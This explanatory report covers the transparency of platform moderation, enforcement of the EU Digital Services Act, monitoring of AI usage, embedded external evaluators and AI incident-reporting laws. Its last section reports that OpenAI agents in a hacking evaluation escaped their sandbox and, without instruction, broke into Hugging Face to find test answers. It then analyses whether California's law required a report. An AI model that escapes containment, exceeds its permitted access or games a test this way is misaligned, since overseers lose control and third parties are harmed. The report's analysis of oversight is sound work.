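| TikTok | 95% automated | 45% of content removals automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of content removals automatic |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98% of content removals automatic |

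Differing definitions may explain some of these gaps. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has people check its software's accuracy, and it may have called removals partly automated for that reason. TikTok's report covered only one month, which overlapped little with the database, so its practice may also have changed. Pinterest's report largely matched its database entries.

X had the most contradictions. It filed 466,400 entries in 100 days, or about 4,700 a day, but declared in its report that it took 2.05 million actions in 54 days, or about 38,000 a day. The difference may be partly legitimate. The Act requires no statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising, and about 1.89 million of the declared actions were against accounts for spam and manipulation. If all of those fell under the exception, the remaining actions would come to only about 3,000 a day, fewer than X filed.

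In its entries, X described 99.8% of the moderated material as synthetic media, but the company's report listed violent speech and abuse as the most common content problems. X also reported that it took every moderation action on the day the content appeared and without any automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider very implausible.

Other entries were too vague to be useful. None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the content. A regulator therefore can't use the database to check whether a platform protects Maltese speakers as well as English speakers. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of 131 million entries that also covered shops and app stores, likewise concluded that companies' self-reporting was not enough.

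A later study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the database could reveal how platforms responded to a known risk, the European Parliament elections of June 2024. It covered 1.58 billion entries from March to October of that year. The platforms' risk assessments had described special election measures, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. The researchers looked for changes in how much and how quickly the same eight platforms moderated, then examined the eight most prominent spikes. Only one was clearly connected with the elections. It came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after they were posted.

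Platforms may have done less than they said, or they may have taken steps that produce no database entries, such as promoting official voting information. Tessa and colleagues could not tell which, partly because so many entries were vague. On average, platforms gave the catch-all reason "scope of platform service" in 42.7% of entries in the database's first months and 41.0% of the later ones. X still reported that people made nearly all its decisions without delay.

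Even perfect entries would record only what a platform did about harmful content, not how much there was. Suppose users post 1,000 scam advertisements in one month and the platform removes 60%. The next month they post 2,000 and it removes 30%. The database shows 600 removals in both months, although the scams left online have risen from 400 to 1,400. To see the change, an outsider would need a sample of all the advertisements, including those the platform missed, and the number of people who saw them.

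### CrowdTangle and the withdrawal of voluntary access

Before the Act, outsiders got such data mostly through tools that companies chose to offer. The best known was CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016. Journalists and researchers used it to follow the spread of public posts on Facebook and Instagram almost as it happened. In 2020 a *New York Times* reporter started using it to publish daily lists of the links that got the most reactions on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected that reactions don't show how many people saw a post. That was a fair criticism, but CrowdTangle users didn't have access to Facebook's viewing figures.

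In 2021 Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team and began publishing its own quarterly list of the most viewed posts. The *New York Times* then revealed that executives had held back an earlier edition, in which the most viewed link was a news story about a doctor who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook released that edition after the *Times* report.

Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds view counts but is open only to approved researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, so most newsrooms lost access. In early 2023, Twitter, now X, had already ended researchers' free access to its data and Reddit had severely restricted access to its own, partly because AI developers were using posts as training data without permission. Trujillo and colleagues note that many research projects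 had to stop.

The Act gave regulators some grounds to object. In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation of Meta, partly because the company planned to close CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement in an election year. Meta added public dashboards for the June elections but still closed the tool in August. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. The legal right to data didn't keep CrowdTangle open, but it did allow regulators to fine companies for restricting access, and X was soon fined for doing so.

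### Fines and binding commitments

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X used a paid blue checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission had drawn on internal company documents, interviews with experts and help from national regulators.

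The moderation database played a smaller part in the case. Tessa and colleagues say that X's lack of transparency was among the reasons the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, but the fine did not cover the strange entries in the database. Two of the three breaches concerned data that X had withheld. X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two breaches.

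Outside evidence mattered more in the case against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. In May 2026 the European Commission fined it €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk that sellers would offer illegal goods. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the evidence, including Temu's risk assessments, its replies to two information requests, and data from customs and product safety authorities. A testing organisation also bought products anonymously for the Commission. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child.

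Temu's own assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated the problem. The Commission could show this because it had product test results and data from the authorities, both of which showed high rates of products breaking the rules. The Commission fined Temu 23 months after the first information request. In October 2026 it accepted a plan under which Temu will analyse its risks and measure whether its remedies work. In November it preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate.

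The Commission has used outside evidence against Meta in the same way. It preliminarily found that Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company had not properly considered external evidence of how many there were on the platforms. Sarah K, writing for a campaign group in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), sees the case as a sign that regulators now test the assessments instead of just collecting them.

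On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had also failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk in its first four yearly assessments, but the risk had remained largely unchanged. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) also lists as evidence Meta's replies to information requests, public sources, and complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators had passed on. A series of assessments can show that a company knew about a problem for years and did too little, even when a single assessment can make it look diligent.

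A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok launched the rewards in France and Spain in April 2024 without first submitting a risk assessment, and the Commission opened an investigation within weeks. Two days after that, TikTok suspended the rewards, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission didn't have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone, because the Act required a risk assessment before the launch.

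The main cases relied on different mixtures of evidence:

| Case | Result by early December 2026 | Main evidence the Commission described |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | Binding commitment, August 2024 | Missing risk assessment |
| X's transparency | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Internal documents, expert interviews |
| Temu's risk assessment | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Company documents, product tests, customs data, information from third parties |
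| Meta's reporting and complaint tools | Binding commitments, November 2026 | Design of the tools, help from the Irish regulator |
| Meta's scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Yearly assessments, company replies, complaints |

The effect of leaks and journalism is harder to trace. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The Commission counted "publicly available external evidence" among its sources for the scam case but didn't name the Reuters articles. It had opened the investigation 18 months before the articles appeared, so they didn't prompt it.

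All five results were product actions, but they could still influence other platforms. Other marketplaces can see from the Temu fine that a general description of online shopping won't be accepted as a risk assessment.

### Guidelines and the review of the Act

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, from July 2025, come closer to a rule change. The Act requires platforms that children can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, but does not specify how. The guidelines recommend specific measures, such as making children's accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use. They are not binding, but Sarah K finds the Commission increasingly willing to judge companies by them. In 2026 it preliminarily found that the addictive design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook broke the Act, citing features such as endless scrolling and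 autoplay.

It is hard to tell which data led to the guidelines. The Commission relied on published research, expert advice, a public consultation and discussions with young people. Platform data may have influenced some of that research, but the first joint report on platforms' risks did not appear until four months after the guidelines. The guidelines pass the test on the body that acted and the document that changed, but largely fail it on the data and the time between the data and the change.

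The reporting system itself provides a better example of a binding change. In November 2024 the Commission adopted compulsory templates for transparency reports, and it later aligned the categories in the moderation database with them. This dealt with one cause of the contradictions that researchers had found. However, the Commission had published a draft of the templates in December 2023, when the first studies were just appearing, so the studies probably supported a decision it was already making.

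The Act also required the Commission to review it and report by 17 November 2025 on which services the strictest duties covered and how the Act fitted with other laws. The report was on time, unlike the American air pollution reviews. It compared the Act with 54 other legal texts but did not evaluate whether people had become safer. The Commission said the report "is not intended to reopen or re-examine the DSA", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission could envisage a far-reaching simplification of digital legislative framework*.

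The first evaluation of the whole Act is due by 17 November 2027, and another is due every five years after that. By the first deadline, the Commission will have four years of risk assessments and perhaps the first results from vetted researchers. It will not have to change anything, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any amendment to the Act's main duties.

### Ofcom's power to revise its codes

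Britain gave its communications regulator, Ofcom, a quicker way to revise the rules. The Online Safety Act of 2023 sets general duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, and Ofcom writes codes of practice that describe specific ways to meet them. A company may choose other measures, but if it follows the relevant parts of a code, the law treats it as having complied. Changing a code therefore changes the rules in practice without amending the Act.

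Ofcom must keep the codes under review and can propose a revision whenever it thinks one is needed. It consults the public and sends a draft to the responsible minister, who can order changes on certain grounds. Parliament then has 40 days to reject the draft. Ofcom collects the evidence as well as drafting the new rule. It can demand information from companies at any stage, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue for those that refuse.

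Ofcom's first codes, on illegal content, took effect on 17 March 2025. On 30 June it was already consulting on additions, including limits on who can interact with children's livestreams and wider use of software that recognises known intimate images shared without consent. It also proposed that platforms prepare crisis plans. In summer 2024, false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport had spread online before riots in several towns. Ofcom asked companies how they had responded and found the response uneven. It proposed the crisis plans about 11 months after the riots, and the event, the responsible body and the intended change are all easy to identify. However, Ofcom learned of the problem from a public emergency and used the companies' information afterwards to work out what had gone wrong.

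Ofcom can also pass on what it learns without changing a code. It publishes profiles of the risks that different kinds of service pose, and when it makes a significant change to a profile, the companies concerned must update their own risk assessments. A company may therefore have to reassess its risks because of evidence from a competitor's platform, before anyone on its own service is harmed.

Researchers are in a weaker position in Britain than in the EU because the Online Safety Act gave them no right to platform data, and a 2025 law only lets ministers create one. Ofcom therefore depends heavily on its own information requests and on what companies and campaigners choose to tell it. Until Ofcom notices a gap in one of its codes, a company can comply with the law by following the code, without addressing the gap.

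## Usage records and access to AI developers' data

Ofcom can demand information from the companies it regulates, but any regulator has to know which records exist before it can ask for the right ones. An AI developer that runs its own service can record almost everything that passes through it:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Users' requests and the model's replies | What the users did next |
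| Tool calls | Instructions an AI agent sent to other software, such as opening a web page or running a program | Often, the effect on other people |
| Account data | Who pays, and when and how much they use the service | Their use of other services |
| Safety flags | Exchanges that an automatic classifier marked as possibly dangerous | Harm the classifier wasn't built to find |
| Internal agent logs | What agents did in training, in tests and in work for the developer, often with their written reasoning | Reasoning the model didn't write down |

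Together these records are called usage telemetry. A company can use them to search for harm without waiting for a report, which is called active surveillance. Matias and Zhang recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that after an OpenAI security evaluation led to one of the break-ins of summer 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The evidence may well have been in the firms' logs before anyone looked for it.

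### What a developer cannot see

The largest gap in developers' usage records is the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a hospital runs one on its own computers, the developer receives no conversations, tool calls or flags. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices, and no developer's logs would record such an attack.

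In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models while people use them. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but the ratings cover models that major companies run for their customers. Someone who downloads a model can often train away its built-in safeguards. None of the 20 was adequate against a technically skilled state that runs the model itself.

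A developer that sells its model to other businesses also doesn't know how they use it unless they monitor the use and share what they learn, according to a finding cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those businesses can miss some of the use themselves, because their staff may put work questions to a chatbot through personal accounts.

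Even a complete record of a conversation may contain no sign of harm. If a pharmacist gives a child the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, the developer sees an ordinary question and a confident answer. If a swindler asks for a friendly letter to a pensioner, the developer cannot tell from the letter that it will be used for fraud.

### Turning conversations into statistics

A developer's staff can't read millions of conversations, and many users would object if they tried. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models while keeping the individual conversations private. Suppose many users ask about medicines in a particular week:

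1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as "converts a child's dose into millilitres". Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Another program groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
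4. A language model reads examples from each group and gives the group a title and a summary, perhaps "Calculating doses of children's medicines".
5. The tool discards very small groups, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private details.
6. Analysts see the titles, summaries and sizes of the groups.

A developer can test the grouping on invented conversations whose topics it already knows. But a tool can sort topics correctly and still miss harm, because the label "converts a child's dose" fits both a right answer and a wrong one. Discarding small groups can also hide harm. If the tool drops groups of fewer than 100 users, a fault that affected 30 people will disappear from the results. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's developers call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off".

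Classifiers can look for harm directly, but they struggle when it is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can still estimate the harmful share:

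$$\text{harmful share} = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

Here $f$ is the share of all conversations flagged, $s$ is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and $e$ is the share of harmless ones that it flags. With the correct values, the formula gives 1,000 harmful conversations. But if $e$ rises from 1% to 1.1% and the analyst still uses 1%, the estimate rises to about 12,200, even though the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed. Users' habits and the classifiers keep changing, so an apparent trend in a rare harm is weak evidence of a real change unless people also read a sample of the conversations.

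Developers publish some of their grouped results. Rao and colleagues cite Clio and a study by Chatterji and colleagues of how people use ChatGPT. Clio's developers warn that the patterns it finds may not hold for other AI systems, whose users and abilities may be quite different.

Outsiders can learn a little about use without a developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied 177,000 tools for AI agents. By early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang, half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many served finance and business operations. Such figures show where regulators might look for harm, but they don't give the total amount of use needed to calculate how often harm occurs, because someone may download a tool and never use it, or use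 it many times.

### What NIST found missing

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In spring 2025 the centre held three workshops, which drew staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and it also reviewed 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six categories. For the invented dosing assistant, they would raise questions like these:

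- Functionality: does it still calculate doses correctly?
- Operations: does it respond promptly when many pharmacies use it at once?
- Human factors: do pharmacists understand its answers and check them?
- Security: can someone trick it into recommending an overdose?
- Compliance: does it meet the rules for medical software?
- Large-scale impacts: does it leave people better off overall?

Human factors came up more in the workshop than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues think could mean researchers have neglected these factors. The papers focused relatively more on security.

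Companies lack trusted standards for any kind of monitoring. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and one did not know "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without such a plan, a company could detect a fault and never investigate it. Participants also wanted better ways to share information between the companies that build models and those that use them. Some thought incident monitoring relied too heavily on news coverage.

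Faults in AI agents are hard to confirm because an agent may act differently when given the same task twice. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, an investigator who repeats the task 20 times has a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) of never seeing it, and might wrongly conclude that the original report was mistaken. Other barriers are cost, competition, a shortage of qualified staff and new versions that arrive faster than people can check them.

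The report records what experts said and wrote, so it can't show how often each gap has led a company to miss real harm. It may remain useful as a list of the questions a monitoring standard would have to settle.

### Connecting the records

Some of these gaps exist because different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to connect information on how companies build models into their products, how people use those products, and the incidents and wider effects that follow. For instance, they suggest combining checks on a model's written reasoning with long-term data on how AI spreads through an industry.

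An invented example shows what the connection would add. Two companies sell pharmacies a dosing assistant built on the same model:

| | Doses calculated | Wrong doses reported | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2,000,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Assistant B | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

The incident reports alone make A look worse. The usage records show that B's reported error rate is five times A's, which is a fair comparison if pharmacists report errors equally often for both. If the developer also discloses when it updated the model, investigators can check whether errors increased in both assistants after the update. An increase in both would suggest a fault in the model, while an increase in B alone would suggest a fault in B's own software.

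These comparisons would require every record to include the application and the model version, just as a report on an implant needs the implant's model and lot number. The proposal also depends on companies that have little reason to share their figures. Stein and colleagues cite other industries that do share such information, and they list data that governments could collect.

### Monitoring plans under the EU's AI Act

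Article 72 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the system. Each provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

The Act originally required the European Commission to set a compulsory template for these plans by February 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that requirement with one to adopt "guidance, including a template" by 2 September 2027. The plans are still compulsory, but the template will only be guidance.

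The change lets providers fit the plan to their product, and the Commission can revise guidance more easily than a binding act. But two providers may measure errors differently, and then nobody can compare their results. Some providers may also have to comply before the guidance is published. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that Article 72 became applicable on 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI covered by certain EU product laws. The deadline for the guidance is 13 months later.

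Article 72 doesn't apply to every chatbot, because a chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. It also doesn't give the public access to the data that providers collect.

### Published summaries and legal demands

Developers also voluntarily publish usage studies and reports on the risks of their models. Anyone can read these, but readers can't check the conversations or tests behind them, and the developer decides which questions to answer.

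A regulator with legal powers can choose its own questions. The 2026 regulation makes the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. With some exceptions, such as AI used by the police, the AI Office can:

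- request information, with fines for false answers and, if it makes the request by formal decision, for incomplete ones;
- enter offices in the EU, copy records and question staff;
- order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it;
- order a company to keep relevant data and documents;
- appoint independent experts to help with monitoring.

A company that defies a formal decision can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. With these powers, the AI Office could obtain records that no company would publish. However, the regulation allows the Office to use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act. It also gives outside researchers no right of access like the one they have to large platforms' data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

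### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors its models everywhere it uses them.

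METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The six staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions.

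A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The published terms for the other two can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

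| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
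| What the evaluator may disclose about them | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one such model. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

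Apollo Research sends six people to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls their right to explain the limits of their work essential. One limit applies to what OpenAI staff tell them. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was off for a week, for example, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo Research's conclusions.

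Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has fallen short, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

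The restriction on internal models could matter a great deal, because the break-ins of summer 2026 began inside the companies. If Transluce made a similar discovery, it might reach only OpenAI's board. OpenAI also says the first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they leave out most ordinary use and won't show, for example, how often ChatGPT gives customers dangerous medical advice.

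### Privacy, trade secrets and independence

People tell chatbots things they would tell few others, and some use them for therapy. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and finds that privacy law for such monitoring lags behind the technology. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activity could identify its user even with names removed. Developers may also have promised business customers not to share their data, and sharing logs that contain personal data may be illegal without consent.

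These are good reasons not to hand over raw conversations, but outsiders often don't need to read them. A regulator could query a developer's logs as the FDA queries health records through Sentinel, receiving only summary results. It would ask to read individual conversations only when the summaries suggested serious harm. Privacy is also a weaker objection to sharing records of the developer's own tests, where the "user" is often another program or a member of staff.

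The main objection to sharing those internal records is the need for secrecy. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Evaluators can also leak secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an accidentally exposed connection in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

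Embedding evaluators in a company reduces the risk of leaks, but secrecy can still limit the evidence they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), embedded evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

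Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that other researchers should be able to see and dispute evidence about AI risk. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants broadly agree on how to do it, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and results, but a weaker one for publishing details that would mainly help a competitor train a better model.

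Private access can still lead to useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had no comparable way to check the company's view.

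Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the arrangement itself, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

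Evaluators lack authority, as the objection says, but they can still find things out and publish them. The AI Office could supply some of that authority by using its new powers to appoint independent experts. A developer could not end these experts' work by withdrawing an invitation, and the regulation requires the AI Office to share the findings of such monitoring with the relevant authorities. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce has named only the board's safety committee as a recipient of its unredacted findings.

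## Which AI incidents must be reported

An AI company's evaluators may learn of an incident before any official does. The legal definition of a reportable incident determines whether the company must tell a government. The first hard case for the existing definitions came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

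### The intrusion at Hugging Face

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. They got out of the sandbox, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

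Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, after more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It was still unclear then whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident by AI systems not yet available to the public.

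The agents' behaviour was alarming, but they injured nobody and the financial damage was limited. Most reporting laws look at the damage.

### Who must report what

Three American states and the EU have passed reporting duties that could cover advanced AI models:

| Rule | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
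| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Phased in with the rules for high-risk systems |
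| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer sends its first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. A company that discovered a cybersecurity breach on 20 July would have until 25 July to report it under the Code. If the breach also counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have until 4 August in California and until 23 July under a 72-hour rule like New York's.

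Congress has not created a similar nationwide duty, though a bill called the FRONTIER Act proposes one. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts. Specific deadlines are also uncommon elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists only six provisions that set one, including two Indian guidelines that allow six hours. It found no rule outside the EU and its member states that ties a defined level of severity to a deadline.

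California requires very little information in an incident report. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a report on the Hugging Face case could leave out details such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI noticed the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

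California also exempts the reports from its public records law, though the emergency office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets European authorities share this information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn of an incident at an American company from those authorities.

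### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.
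3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

On 10 August California's emergency office said that the intrusion had not met the threshold for a report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, describes the political argument that followed. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. That leaves deception, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena find something to say on both sides of each:

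| Condition | Reason to think the case met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls | They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may have simply used every available means, and nothing public showed that they tried to hide it |
| The evaluation was not designed to elicit this | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking in a controlled environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company | OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off their safety filters |
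| The case showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a complex attack without human direction | A small loss with no injuries is a long way from mass casualties |

The law excludes only deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit, so KQED went too far in reporting that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A test of hacking skill isn't necessarily a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. The condition on catastrophic risk is harder to meet, and since the law requires all three conditions, the emergency office could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report.

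The definition is hard to apply because an official often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident points to a greater risk, without the details that a report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law therefore requires these questions to be answered before anyone has to supply the evidence.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it doesn't fill the gap. Suppose an agent gets into the control system of a chemical plant and might release a toxic gas, but nobody has been hurt. The danger is imminent, yet SB 53 would require the developer to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

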